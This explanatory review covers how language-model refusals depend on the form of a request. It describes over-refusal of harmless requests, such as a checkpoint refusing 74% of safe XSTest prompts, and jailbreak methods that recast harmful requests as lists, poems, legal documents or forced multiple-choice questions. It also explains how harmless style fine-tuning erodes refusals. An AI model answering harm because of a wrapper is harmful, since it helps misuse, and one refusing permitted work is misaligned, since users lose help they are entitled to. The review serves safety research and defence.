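# When Language Models Judge Requests by Their Form Instead of Their Content

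## How refusal is taught, and how form can be separated from content

A large language model is a program that continues text. Companies turn it into an assistant by training it further on examples of requests and good replies. Safety training, which is part of this process, teaches the model to decline harmful requests and answer harmless ones. The decision should depend on a request's content (what it asks for and what an answer would enable). In practice, it also depends on the request's form (its layout, sentence type, notation, or the kind of output it demands).

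As a harmless example, suppose a bakery wants its assistant to keep a lemon cake recipe secret. A customer can ask how the bakery makes the cake, ask for a checklist of the steps, or paste in a blank recipe card with spaces for ingredients and oven time. The customer can also tell the assistant to enter the recipe into a shopping program, which it would do through a tool call, a structured message that makes another piece of software act. Answering any of these requests would reveal the recipe, so the assistant should refuse all four while the bakery's rule stands and answer all four if the bakery drops it. The checklist and the card are wrappers, which are forms placed around a request that leave its content unchanged. An assistant that refuses the question but fills in the card is judging the request by its form.

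### Learning to refuse from examples

Before any safety training, a developer pretrains the model on an enormous amount of text. By learning to predict what comes next, the model picks up the conventions of recipes, contracts, computer programs and questionnaires.

The next stage is supervised fine-tuning. The developer collects pairs of a request x and a reply y, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make each reply more probable, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Formally, it minimises the sum of −log π(y_t | x, y_1 … y_{t−1}) over the tokens of the reply, where π is the probability that the model gives to the next token. For safety, the developer adds harmful requests and pairs each with a refusal. Even a small share of such pairs can have a large effect. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) mixed 20,000 ordinary examples with 1,000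 harmful requests and their refusals. After training on this mix, two open models of seven and eight billion parameters, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, refused more than 90% of harmful test requests.

Many developers add a training stage that compares or scores whole replies. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) describes 58,272 comparison pairs for the open model Apertus. In 53,184 of them, the request is harmless, the preferred reply is a helpful answer, and the rejected reply is a needless refusal. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) explains that OpenAI trained its earlier reasoning models with reinforcement learning that rewarded replies according to whether the model had correctly refused.

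A refusal in the training set shows the model what to output but not which property of the request calls for it, and several properties may fit the examples equally well. A spurious cue is a feature that accompanied harmful or harmless requests in training but does not make a request harmful or harmless. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for help with a deceptive testimonial video. Fine-tuning teaches the model to associate refusal with the request's phrases "can you help me" and "create a video" as well as with the deception.

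They tested the idea directly. For each harmful training request, the OpenAI model GPT-4o removed the harmful part and kept everything else. Xue and colleagues then put the cleaned requests to an "uncensored" version of Llama 3, before and after safety training. The training objective was a weighted sum:

L = α · (loss on harmful requests with refusals) + (1 − α) · (loss on harmless requests with answers)

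Before training, the model refused 3.63% of the cleaned requests. After training with α = 1, which uses only harmful requests, it refused all the cleaned requests. With α = 0.2, which gives harmless examples four times the weight of harmful ones, it still refused 71.37%. The model refused 45.38% of looser rewordings that dropped several of the original details.

The choice of harmless examples mattered more than their number. With about 22,000 general-purpose instructions as the harmless half, the same Llama model refused 95.75% of a set of school arithmetic problems. With 248 harmless examples built from the cleaned requests, it refused 0.99%. The general instructions had little in common with the harmful requests, so the model could satisfy both halves of the objective without detecting the harm. But as refusals of the arithmetic problems fell, the share of harmful requests that got past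 refusal rose from 1.36% to 7.95% on one set. All these figures come from a search for stock refusal phrases, a crude method that misses polite evasion.

Lu and colleagues offer a mechanism. When a training step makes the reply y more likely for a request x, it also changes the probability of y for some other request x′, roughly in proportion to a similarity K(x′, x):

ΔP(y | x′) ∝ K(x′, x)

K compares how the two requests affect the model's parameters. Lu and colleagues found that K was high between harmful requests and harmless ones that sound harmful, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). It stayed high throughout fine-tuning, and refusals of both kinds rose together. Kim and Kim (2026) make the same point in *Refuse without Refusal* by treating a request as the sum of its semantic intent and surface pattern. They offer this as a way to think about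 the two signals and don't suggest that the network stores them separately. Experiments on the model's internal activity are needed to test whether it has separate directions for harm and refusal.

### Forms outside the safety training

The proportionality also suggests the opposite error, which Lu and colleagues did not test. If a new layout puts a harmful request far from every harmful training example, K is small and little of the learned refusal carries over.

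*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) offered a similar hypothesis earlier, without the mathematics. It studied GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3, all released in March and April 2023, and proposed two reasons why safety training fails. The first is competing objectives, where a prompt makes a model's training to follow instructions conflict with its training to refuse. The second is mismatched generalization. Pretraining covers a larger and more varied body of text than safety training does, so a model acquires abilities in forms for which it never saw a refusal. It can then carry out a harmful request in a form that its safety training doesn't cover. Wei and colleagues listed unusual output formats among the likely gaps.

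They also argued that scale alone would not help and might hurt, because a larger model handles more forms and the safety data must grow to cover them. They could observe only the models' behaviour and had to infer what the companies' safety data lacked, so mismatched generalization remained a hypothesis about training even where it predicted the failures well.

### A requirement for linked inputs

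In *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem*, Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues (2025) define what it means for a system's safety not to depend on a request's form. A link M pairs each member of one set of inputs with exactly one member of another, such as English requests with their Welsh translations. The link is structural if both inputs in every pair have the same meaning. A system is M-link safe if, for every linked pair, a safe response to one input guarantees a safe response to the other.

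Taken literally, this definition requires only consistency. A model that gives harmful answers to both members of every pair satisfies it, as does a model that refuses everything. Separate measures are therefore needed for how often a model answers harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones.

It does catch failures that averages hide. Broomfield and colleagues compared harmful requests in a single message with the same text spread over several turns of conversation, on GPT, Claude 3 and Llama 3 models. The average success rates were close, 21.0% and 24.1%. Yet of the attacks that succeeded against Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% worked only over several turns and 8.3% only in a single message. (The same paper proposes a guardrail that first rewrites an input as plain English.)

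Experiments on form use matched pairs, which are two versions of one request that differ only in form. When a model refuses one version and answers the other, neither the topic nor the severity of the request can explain the difference. Software engineers call this method metamorphic testing, which *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026) describes as testing relations between related inputs. It lets a tester spot an inconsistency without knowing the correct output.

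### When two requests have the same meaning

Testing whether a model responds to form requires inputs that differ only in form, and it is hard to establish that they do. Broomfield and colleagues concede that there is no universal standard for measuring how far apart two texts are in meaning. They accept two inputs as equivalent if they are equally harmful and either the transformation between them is clearly specified and reasonable, as with translation, or their embeddings are sufficiently similar. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, and texts on similar subjects get similar lists.

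A similarity threshold on embeddings is convenient but can be very loose. In *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) built a collection of about 10,000 prompts from clusters of paraphrases. They accepted a paraphrase as keeping the original intent if the cosine similarity was at least 0.60, where 1 means that the two embeddings point in the same direction. Two requests about the same cake, one for its history and one for its recipe, might well reach 0.60 despite their different intents.

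Checks show that rewriting a harmful request sometimes changes its intent. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, rewrote 370 harmful requests in four ways and had a model compare each rewrite with its original. The model judged the intent intact in 94.1% of the versions that mixed English and Chinese, 93.8% of the translations and 91.9% of the paraphrases, but only 82.4% of the indirect or hypothetical phrasings, because some had softened into abstract questions. A model that answers one of those questions may have received a milder request.

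Layout can also change content in the opposite direction. The question "How do you make the lemon cake?" can be answered with a vague reply about butter and lemons, but a recipe card with blanks for grams and minutes requires quantities. A completed card would therefore be more useful to someone making the cake. Researchers who compare the two must either ask for the same detail in both or accept that part of the difference in results may come from content.

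There is also disagreement over what should count as content. Yuan and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3 fully answered one wording of a technical request but refused a more malicious-sounding wording that asked for exactly the same information. If content is what an answer would enable, the two requests are a matched pair and o3 failed. If content also includes the user's apparent intent, o3 applied its rule correctly and the rule was flawed. OpenAI took roughly the second view, and for GPT-5 it shifted the emphasis of safety training from the user's intent to the safety of the output.

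### Counting harmful answers

The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests in a test that a model answers harmfully. The term comes from security research, and it applies even when the "attack" only changes a request's layout. Papers score responses differently. Broomfield and colleagues ran some tests several times and counted a success if any run produced a response with a harm score above zero. Wei and colleagues used a third label, "unclear", for replies that were neither refusals nor on topic, because a model that misreads a request has not refused it.

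A judge is a person or a model that sorts replies into refusals, safe answers and harmful answers, and most large tests use a model. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four model judges with 6,642 human labels on a five-level scale, from explicit refusal to full compliance, and counts level three and above as harmful. On sets with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, the judges did little better than chance. On some requests, they agreed almost perfectly with one another and were wrong.

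The humans labelled only replies that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out the many easy refusals. We can therefore infer little from the near-chance result about accuracy over a whole test, but a good deal about attack success rate (ASR), because flagged replies are the ones counted as successes.

Judges can do much better on ordinary material. Zhou and colleagues compared their judge, a Claude model, with one human annotator on 185 replies and found a kappa of 0.86 for harmful compliance (0 is chance agreement, 1 is perfect). Reliability also varies by subject. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that model judges recognise explicit violence more reliably than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance.

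Judging errors are dangerous for matched pairs when they vary with form. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) reports a widespread shortcut in safety classifiers, in which refusal wording can cause a harmful reply to be classified as harmless. An essay has room for such wording but a completed recipe card does not, so a judge that uses this shortcut could create a difference between forms that the model under test never showed. Zhou and colleagues checked for this kind of bias across languages, and their judge's kappa was 0.92 on English replies, 0.82 on Chinese ones and 0.81 on mixed ones.

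### Counting needless refusals

Over-refusal is the refusal of a harmless request, and ASR is blind to it. Imagine a test with 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests:

| Model | Harmful requests answered | ASR | Harmless requests refused | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 0 | 0% | 100 | 100% |
| Usually tells them apart | 5 | 5% | 8 | 8% |

The first model gets a perfect score on attack success rate (ASR), but so would a program that replied to every message with the same apology. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, propose subtracting the refusal rate on harmless requests from the refusal rate on harmful ones. This "harm gap" is 0 points for the first model and 87 for the second.

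Real training runs come close to the first row. In *Safety for Whom?* (2026), refusal training on only harmful political prompts cut unsafe behaviour on broader tests from 26.26% to 0.14%. The same checkpoint refused 74% of the prompts in XSTest, a standard set of safe prompts that sound unsafe, up from 2% before. Current products show milder versions of this tradeoff. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious cybersecurity requests in its coding tool much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 did, but also refuses more legitimate ones.

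Changing a request's form can lead a model to answer harmful requests or refuse harmless ones, so experiments on form need to count both. Zhou and colleagues did this for GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. Depending on the model, 5% to 13% of harmful requests got a safe response in their original wording but a harmful answer in at least one rewrite. Among harmless requests, 6% to 18% got an answer in the original wording but a refusal in at least one rewrite. Chance variation does not explain the changes on harmful requests, since none of the 370 safety labels changed when they sent the original wording five times to two of the models. No single rewrite was the most dangerous across all five models. The two ranges are only loosely comparable because the harmful and harmless requests came from different collections. The rewrites changed wording, language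 and framing, but every request remained ordinary prose.

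## Requests for lists, legal documents and code: a study of 36 models

People often tell a model what kind of output they want, such as a list, a contract or a piece of code. Many harmful requests in the standard safety tests do the same. A model may fail one of these tests because it missed the harm or because it responded to the requested format. In *When Style Breaks Safety*, Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the effect of the format. They tested 36 open models from five families (Llama, Gemma, Qwen, Mistral and OLMo), then fine-tuned a few models on harmless data to find out where the weakness comes from and how to prevent it.

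### Splitting each request in two

The study used 2,134 harmful queries from seven public test sets. AdvBench, a widely used collection of harmful instructions, supplied 514, a set of medical requests supplied 446, and the smallest set supplied 99. For each query, GPT-4o wrote the core intent as a short phrase, using only words from the query, and the rest counted as style. If the bakery's secret recipe again stands in for a harmful subject, "Create a list of steps for baking the lemon cake" splits into the style phrase "create a list of steps for" and the intent "baking the lemon cake".

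Each model answered the full queries and the bare intents, and GPT-4o judged the replies. Xiao and colleagues call the difference ASR inflation:

ASR inflation = ASR(full queries) − ASR(bare intents)

It was above zero for 32 of the 36 models. Scoring with two other judges, Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, produced closely matching trends. Their agreement with GPT-4o was good (kappa 0.77 and 0.86), so a quirk of one judge is unlikely to explain the result, though an error common to all three could still affect it.

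Inflation had no significant correlation with size among these models, although Wei and colleagues had warned that scale might make such failures worse. It also had no significant correlation with release date, so newer models were not reliably better.

Longer style phrases were associated with slightly more inflation, but the correlation across queries was only 0.129, so length explains less than 2% of the variation. Inflation was even more weakly correlated with the phrase's complexity. Style phrases therefore don't seem to work mainly by hiding the harmful part in extra text.

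Attention was a better predictor of inflation. All these models are transformers, in which attention weights set how much each token draws on the tokens before it. Xiao and colleagues compared the attention each model gave to style words with the attention it gave to intent words. Models that gave relatively more attention to style words tended to have higher inflation, with a rank correlation of 0.456 (1 would mean that the two measures ranked the models in the same order, and 0 that the rankings were unrelated).

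The correlation is moderate and doesn't establish that attention causes the failures. Researchers also dispute how far attention weights explain a model's behaviour, as Xiao and colleagues acknowledge. The correlation was not significant on two of the seven test sets, XSTest and the medical set. The harmful prompts in XSTest are so blunt that the models answered only about 3% of them, which left little for a style phrase to inflate. The scenarios in the medical set are ambiguous, and the models hardly differed in how they divided their attention.

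OLMo, whose developers publish its training data, offers a further clue. The style phrases associated with inflation overlapped more with OLMo's instruction-tuning data than the other style phrases did. If a model is trained on thousands of harmless requests for lists, each answered with a list, asking for a list may become a spurious cue that a request is fine to answer.

### Whether the bare intent is the same request

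The full query and the bare intent are not always comparable. "Baking the lemon cake" isn't clearly a request, and a model might respond by asking what the user wants to know or by saying that lemon cake is popular in spring. A judge would count neither reply as providing the recipe. The ASR for bare intents could therefore be low for reasons unrelated to safety training, and the formula would still count the difference as inflation.

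In some of the published examples, extracting the intent changes more than the layout. One query asks for an explanation of how to write a deceptive email, but its extracted intent is an order to write the email. Another asks for a script, which is the harmful product, but the extracted intent omits it. A third loses its demand for detailed instructions. Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) found in *Mood Matters* that models refuse commands more readily than most other sentence types, so reducing a question to a command may by itself lower the ASR. Most of these changes would make the inflation look larger than it is.

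Xiao and colleagues answer part of this objection with a smaller controlled test. They picked 50 harmful intents at random from the seven sets and checked them by hand. Then they added a style to each intent instead of removing one, and compared the styled version with the unstyled one on all 36 models. Every style raised the average ASR:

| Added style | Average rise in ASR (percentage points) |
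|---|---|
| Shakespearean English | 28.7 |
| News story | 13.4 |
| Poem | 10.2 |
| Legal document | 5.1 |
| Code | 3.5 |
| List | 1.5 |

This removes the problem of careless extraction, because the same intent appears on both sides of the comparison. It doesn't fully remove the problem of the bare phrase, because adding "write a news story to" supplies a style and also turns a fragment into an explicit order. But all six styles supply an order of some kind. If the order were the main cause, all six should have raised the ASR by similar amounts. The list raised it by 1.5 points and Shakespearean English by 28.7, so most of the gap must come from the styles themselves.

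Some of the styles may also change the content. A news story about a stolen cake recipe needn't contain the recipe, and a poem is unlikely to include oven temperatures. A model could reasonably be more willing to write either one, yet a judge might mark the result as harmful because of its subject. Shakespearean English comes closest to changing only the form, since it changes the language of the answer without specifying the kind of document. It also had the largest effect and raised the attack success rate (ASR) of 31 of the 36 models.

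Compared with the control, requests for lists, legal documents and code had a much smaller effect than the headline count of 32 models suggests. With 50 intents, each additional harmful answer adds two percentage points to a model's ASR, and the average rise for lists was less than one extra answer per model. Legal styling raised the ASR of only 16 of the 36 models, so a minority must have produced the average increase. As released, most of these models were not much more likely to give a harmful answer when the request was for a list or a contract.

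The full queries and the control support Xiao and colleagues' suggestion that test makers report results both for harmful intents alone and for the same intents combined with common styles. Otherwise, two test sets on the same harmful subjects can give different scores because one contains more requests for lists.

### Harmless training data that weakens refusal

Organizations often fine-tune released models for their own use. A law firm might train one on contracts, or a newspaper on its own articles. Xiao and colleagues suspected that this kind of training teaches a model to comply with requests in a particular style, whatever the subject. They call the process superficial style alignment.

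To test this, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model that Meta released in 2024, on harmless instructions in different styles. A plain instruction might ask the model to explain the role of analytics in marketing, and the styled versions asked for the same explanation as a list or a poem. The phrase naming the style came at either the start or the end of the instruction. Another training set had a diverse mix of styles. The researchers also mixed the styled data with plain versions in three proportions. They tested every resulting model on harmful requests in six styles and ran each experiment three times.

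All the training sets raised the attack success rate (ASR), even though none contained anything harmful. The ASR rose most when the harmful requests matched the style of the training data. A model trained on harmless lists became especially likely to answer harmful requests for lists, and a model trained on poems became especially likely to answer harmful requests for poems. The effect became prominent soon after 40% of the first pass through the data. Mixing in more plain instructions largely removed it, while moving the style phrase from the start of the instruction to the end made little difference. The experiment was repeated with news stories and legal documents, using 1,000 training examples for each style, and showed the same pattern.

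The proportionality that Lu and colleagues describe would predict this, since two requests for lists are similar in form even when one is about marketing and the other is harmful. A training set made up entirely of answered list requests contains no examples that would correct the error.

The model had mostly learned to respond to the style of a request, rather than to a particular string of words like the secret trigger phrase an attacker can plant in training data (a "backdoor"). Xiao and colleagues tested this by varying the wording and the style separately. After training on requests for lists, ASR was still significantly higher for harmful list requests in quite different words. The rise was considerably smaller when the training and test requests shared only their opening words and asked for different styles. Matching on a generic opening such as "create" also had much less effect than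 matching on a request for a list. A filter that searched for stock phrases would therefore miss many of the affected requests.

### Why lists did the widest damage

List training also raised the ASR for harmful requests in other styles. It had the largest overall effect of any training set, while the diverse mix had the smallest. List training's large effect is surprising because adding a list style to a request barely affected the released models in the control test.

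Earlier work offers a possible reason. In *What is in Your Safe Data?*, He, Xia and Henderson (2024) looked for the harmless examples that most weaken a model's safety when a developer fine-tunes on them. Their main model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, released in 2023, at first answered none of 520 harmful instructions by their strictest measure. It answered 13% after fine-tuning on 100 random examples from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers, and 71% after fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples they had selected. Fine-tuning on 100 openly harmful examples resulted in 65.8%.

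They selected the examples by similarity. One method compared the model's internal state at the end of a harmless answer with its state at the end of a harmful one. Another used gradients, which determine how a training step changes the model's parameters. For a harmless example z and a harmful example z′,

ℓ(z′; θ) − ℓ(z′; θ′) ≈ η ⟨∇ℓ(z; θ), ∇ℓ(z′; θ)⟩

Here ℓ is the training loss (a lower loss means a more probable answer), θ and θ′ are the parameters before and after one training step on z, and η is the step size. If the two gradients on the right point in similar directions, a step on the harmless example also makes the harmful answer more likely. He and colleagues computed the gradients over the first ten tokens of each answer, because the opening words usually show whether a reply is a refusal.

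Many of the selected examples were lists, bullet points or mathematics problems. Random samples of mathematics data also did more damage than random samples of general instructions. A plausible reason is that a full answer to a harmful "how to" question is often written as numbered steps. Training on harmless lists would then strengthen a model's tendency to give the kind of answer that many harmful requests call for, even when they never mention a list.

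When the researchers ranked Alpaca examples by gradient similarity to harmful answers alone, the lowest-ranked examples did as much damage as the highest-ranked, with attack success rates of 53.1% and 46.6% respectively. The ranking worked only after they also subtracted each example's similarity to refusals. The attack success rate was then 66.5% for the top 100 examples and 3.8% for the bottom 100. An example seems to be dangerous when it pulls the model both towards harmful answers and away from refusals.

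### SafeStyle: adding refusals in the same style

Xiao and colleagues propose a defence called SafeStyle, based on the idea that if harmless lists train a model to always answer list requests, a few refused list requests should correct this. A developer who is about to fine-tune a model on 10,000 instructions in some style adds 50 harmful requests rewritten in that style, each paired with a refusal. Because the style then appears with both answers and refusals, the model has to use something else to determine which requests to refuse.

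The refusals come from an earlier paper, *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, by Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023). They turned 2,000 questions from an Anthropic collection of hostile prompts into instructions and had GPT-3.5 Turbo write the refusals. They found that a small set of such examples greatly improved the safety of fine-tuned models, and that phrasing a prompt as an instruction, a question or an opinion strongly affected how safe the response was.

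Xiao and colleagues first checked whether the style of the refusals matters. Refusals in other styles also reduced the ASR of a Llama model trained on lists, but only poem-style refusals fully preserved the original level of safety in one trained on poems. They then compared SafeStyle with several alternatives on three models released in 2024 or 2025 (Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma 3 12B). The table gives the change in Llama's ASR from before fine-tuning, measured on requests in the same style as the training data.

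| Style | No safety examples | Safety examples in their original styles | SafeStyle |
|---|---|---|---|
| List | +28.0 | −3.2 | −3.6 |
| Poem | +39.4 | +16.6 | −1.5 |
| News story | +34.2 | +4.5 | −8.2 |
| Legal document | +56.7 | +9.6 | −8.6 |
| Shakespearean English | +13.2 | −6.9 | −34.0 |
| Code | +36.0 | −1.7 | −8.4 |

(All figures are percentage points.)

Fine-tuning on harmless legal documents without safety examples raised the attack success rate (ASR) for harmful legal-style requests by more than 50 percentage points. With SafeStyle, the model was safer after fine-tuning than before it in every style. The code training data mostly presented ordinary subjects as code functions and contained little real programming, so we can't infer from the code results how training on real software would affect safety.

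The middle column helps separate the effect of having safety examples from the effect of matching their style. For lists, ordinary safety examples provided nearly all the benefit, and matching the style added 0.4 points. For legal documents and poems, matching added about 18 points. The difference was larger still for the small Qwen model. Legal training raised its ASR by 70.5 points with no safety examples and by 44.5 with ordinary ones, but lowered it by 6.4 with SafeStyle. Matching thus seems most useful for styles that are rare in the available safety data.

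SafeStyle gave the lowest ASR in 23 of 24 combinations of model and training data. The exception was Gemma trained on code, where a safety reminder in the model's standing instructions gave a slightly lower one. The Llama results broadly held under Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, although Qwen3Guard's results showed no difference between SafeStyle and ordinary safety examples for lists.

Real training sets mix many styles, so GPT-4o first extracts the style phrases from the data. The developer then samples ten common word pairs from those phrases, and GPT-4o works one or more of them into each refusal. On Dolly, a collection of about 15,000 instructions, fine-tuning without safety examples raised Llama's attack success rate by 41.6 points. With ordinary safety examples, the rate fell by 3.7 points, and with SafeStyle it fell by 4.5. Matching the style of the safety examples to the training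 data had only a small advantage on this varied collection, which fits the finding that diverse training data did the least style-specific damage.

### Costs and untested styles

Developers fine-tune a model on a style to make it write well in that style, so a defence that spoils the writing would be of little use. Xiao and colleagues measured quality with AlpacaEval, in which a judge compares a model's answers to ordinary instructions with those of a reference model. The score is the model's win rate, corrected for length. Training on lists raised Llama's win rate on list requests by 8.6 points without safety examples and by 7.0 points with SafeStyle. For legal documents, SafeStyle reduced the gain from 19.7 to 16.4 points. It lowered the scores for poems and news stories by about 0.2 points each and slightly raised those for code and Shakespearean English.

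These losses look small compared with those from a competing method that limits how far training can change the opening tokens of a reply. That method also kept Llama's ASR close to its original level on list requests, but it cut the gain in list quality to 2.9 points. Across all three models, SafeStyle ranked in the middle of the seven approaches on quality and clearly first on safety. Adding more than 50 refusals lowered the ASR further but reduced quality more.

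The evidence on unseen styles is more limited. Xiao and colleagues trained Llama on news stories or legal documents and tested it on the original 2,134 queries and on versions of them in all six styles. SafeStyle lowered the ASR by 0.6 to 1.6 points, and ordinary safety examples lowered it by 0.3 to 1.0 points. Matching the training style therefore added less than one point of protection. The six-style average also includes the style the model was trained on, so it doesn't measure only transfer to unseen styles.

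One of the comparison figures is difficult to reconcile with the main results. Without a defence, the ASR of the model trained on news stories rose by an average of only 1.6 points across the six styles, yet it rose by 34.2 points on news-style requests alone. Both figures can be true only if ASR fell by about five points on average in the other five styles, but in the earlier experiments, harmless fine-tuning raised ASR in every style. The unseen-style results suggest that SafeStyle does no harm outside its training style, but they give little indication of how much it helps there.

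Over-refusal remains a concern because Bianchi and colleagues found that too many safety examples can make a model refuse harmless requests. SafeStyle's 50 refusals make up only about 0.5% of the training data, and the stable win rates suggest that the models kept answering ordinary instructions. But ordinary instructions rarely sound dangerous, so a model trained on refusals in legal style could score well on AlpacaEval and still refuse to draft a sales contract for kitchen knives. Detecting this would require matched harmless requests on sensitive subjects, written in the same legal style.

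## Multiple-choice questions and forms that leave no place to refuse

A model can decline a request for a list or a contract in an ordinary sentence, but a multiple-choice question often comes with an instruction to pick one of the listed answers, and a refusal is rarely among them. Suppose a customer asks which of four ingredients flavours the bakery's lemon cake, and all four belong to the secret recipe. Any choice would reveal part of the recipe, so the assistant can protect it only by ignoring the instruction to choose.

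Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, showed how much an instruction to choose an option can matter on a harmless task. They gave ten models 62 political propositions, each with four degrees of agreement to choose from. When the prompt only listed the options, two 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 made at most one valid choice between them. Models that avoided choosing usually explained that an AI has no personal opinions. Once the prompt told the GPT-3.5 models to choose, at least 80.6% of their answers were valid, but GPT-4 still almost never chose.

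### From an open question to a forced choice

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with harmful requests in *When Choices Become Risks*. They wrote 300 questions in Chinese, 60 in each of five categories, and translated them into English. The categories are public disorder, deception of institutions, violence, fraud and property crime, and invasion of privacy. Each question asks how to do something harmful, and all four options are harmful but plausible answers.

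The study tested 14 models from 2024 and 2025 on every question in seven formats. The series starts with the open question, adds the options and then an instruction to choose, and ends with requests for reasons, a procedure and alternatives. Qwen3-8B was tested with and without a reasoning stage, which makes 15 settings. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on the Chinese questions for some of the models.

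| Model | Open question | Choice with reasons | Choice with reasons and a procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.3% | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.0% | 5.7% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4o | 1.0% | 31.0% | 11.3% |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.7% | 65.7% | 20.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.0% | 72.3% | 49.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.3% | 78.0% | 6.0% |
| Average of all 15 settings | 5.0% | 56.3% | 35.0% |

GPT-5 gave harmful answers to at most five of the 300 questions (1.7%), while DeepSeek-V3.2 went from none to nearly three quarters. Harmful answers rose similarly on the English questions, where DeepSeek-V3.2 reached 96.7%.

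GPT-5's low figure did not hold for other questions. Chen and colleagues had three models write new Chinese questions with harmful options. On the set GPT-5 wrote, its own ASR was 82.7% and Claude Sonnet 4's was 99.7%. A model can therefore be robust on one set of multiple-choice questions and not on another. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the new questions may be closer to the border between harmful and acceptable, so comparing the two sets doesn't show how changing a request's form affects the response.

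### What counts as a harmful choice

When a question has options, a reply also counts as harmful if it prefers, ranks or justifies one of the harmful options, so some of the rise in the attack success rate (ASR) comes from a broader definition of success. Someone who already has four ideas learns less from hearing which is best than from a full answer.

It is also unclear whether the study counted replies that consist only of an option letter. Its stated definition excludes them, but its rule for human annotators counted any selection. When Chen and colleagues told GPT-4o to choose without explaining, they still recorded an ASR of 30.0%, almost the same as with explanations.

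A stricter measure, Severe-ASR, was meant to count only replies with executable steps, concrete procedures or information that makes the harm substantially easier. Its average on the Chinese questions rose from 4.7% when they were open-ended to 53.4% when models were told to choose an option and give reasons. But the judge, GPT-4o, was instructed to also count replies that gave logical reasons in support of a harmful option, which is what the format asked for. The request for reasons can't account for the whole rise, though, because the average had already reached about 35% when the prompt told models to choose but didn't ask for reasons.

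The judge seems fairly reliable. On a sample of 300 replies, it agreed with human labels 96.0% of the time for ordinary ASR and 92.7% for the stricter severe-ASR. Chen and colleagues also replaced the harmful options with harmless ones while keeping the harmful question and the format. The four models they tested still usually chose an option, but severe-ASR fell from between 26.7% and 71.0% to at most 2.0%. The judge was evidently not marking replies as harmful just because they answered a multiple-choice question.

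Newer models also score differently on multiple-choice and open questions, though the evidence concerns other kinds of safety. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) compared the two formats on 220 matched items. On questions that test whether a model simply agrees with the user, Claude Opus 4.6 gave an independent answer 42.1% of the time in multiple-choice form and 75.0% in open form. For GPT-5.2, the figures were 57.1% and 60.0%. A program scored the multiple-choice answers and a model judged the open ones, so Gringras attributes the gaps to the whole method of measurement rather than to a change in the models' underlying safety.

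### Why asking for a procedure brought refusals back

Many models gave fewer harmful answers when the prompt also asked for a concrete procedure. On the Chinese questions, Llama-3.1-8B's rate of harmful answers fell from 78.0% to 6.0%, and the average rate fell by 21.4 points. Asking for alternatives as well lowered the average by only another 2.4 points.

A likely reason is that the longer prompt looks more like the requests that models learn to refuse. A question with four options resembles an exam, but asking for a procedure as well turns it back into an open "how to" request. This also changes the content. Steps would enable more harm than a stated preference, so a model that judges content should also refuse the longer prompt more often.

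The refusals returned even though the question, the options and the instruction to choose were all still there, so the multiple-choice layout can't have made the harm undetectable to these models. Chen and colleagues did not test what caused the recovery. It was much weaker in English, where the average fell by only about five points and DeepSeek-V3.2 fell only from 96.7% to 94.7%.

### Unrecognised harm or a missing refusal

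There are two main explanations for the failures. The *unrecognised harm* explanation is that a multiple-choice question looks so much like an exam that the model doesn't detect the harm in the request. Wei and colleagues would call this mismatched generalization. The *missing refusal* explanation is that the model can detect the harm, but it follows an instruction to choose from answers that don't include refusal. Wei and colleagues would call this competing objectives.

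Adding a fifth option, a refusal, helps to weigh the two. It leaves the harmful question and the four harmful options as they were, so it should make little difference if the layout has hidden the harm. If the model lacks only a permitted way to refuse, it should make a large one. Chen and colleagues tried this on the English questions, using the format that asks for a choice with reasons:

| Model | ASR without a refusal option | ASR with a refusal option |
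|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.3% | 0.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.7% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 34.3% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3-Max | 66.0% | 1.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 96.7% | 6.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.0% | 64.7% |

For every model except Llama, this favours the explanation that models give harmful answers because the form has no option to refuse. DeepSeek-V3.2 gave a harmful answer to almost every question without a refusal option and to about one in fifteen with it. Llama picked the refusal option only 2.0% of the time. It refused in its own words in another 33.3% of cases, barely more often than it did without the option, so the lack of a refusal option cannot be its main problem.

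The extra option permits a refusal, but it also mentions refusing, which may prompt a model to look for harm it would otherwise have missed. A safety reminder in GPT-4o's standing instructions lowered its ASR to the same 1.3%, even though the list of options still contained no refusal. Evidently, prompting GPT-4o to put safety first mattered more than giving it a refusal option. A neutral fifth option such as "none of these" would better separate the effect of permitting a refusal from the effect of mentioning one. Harmless questions with a refusal option would also be a useful control, because a model that often chose that option would be over-refusing.

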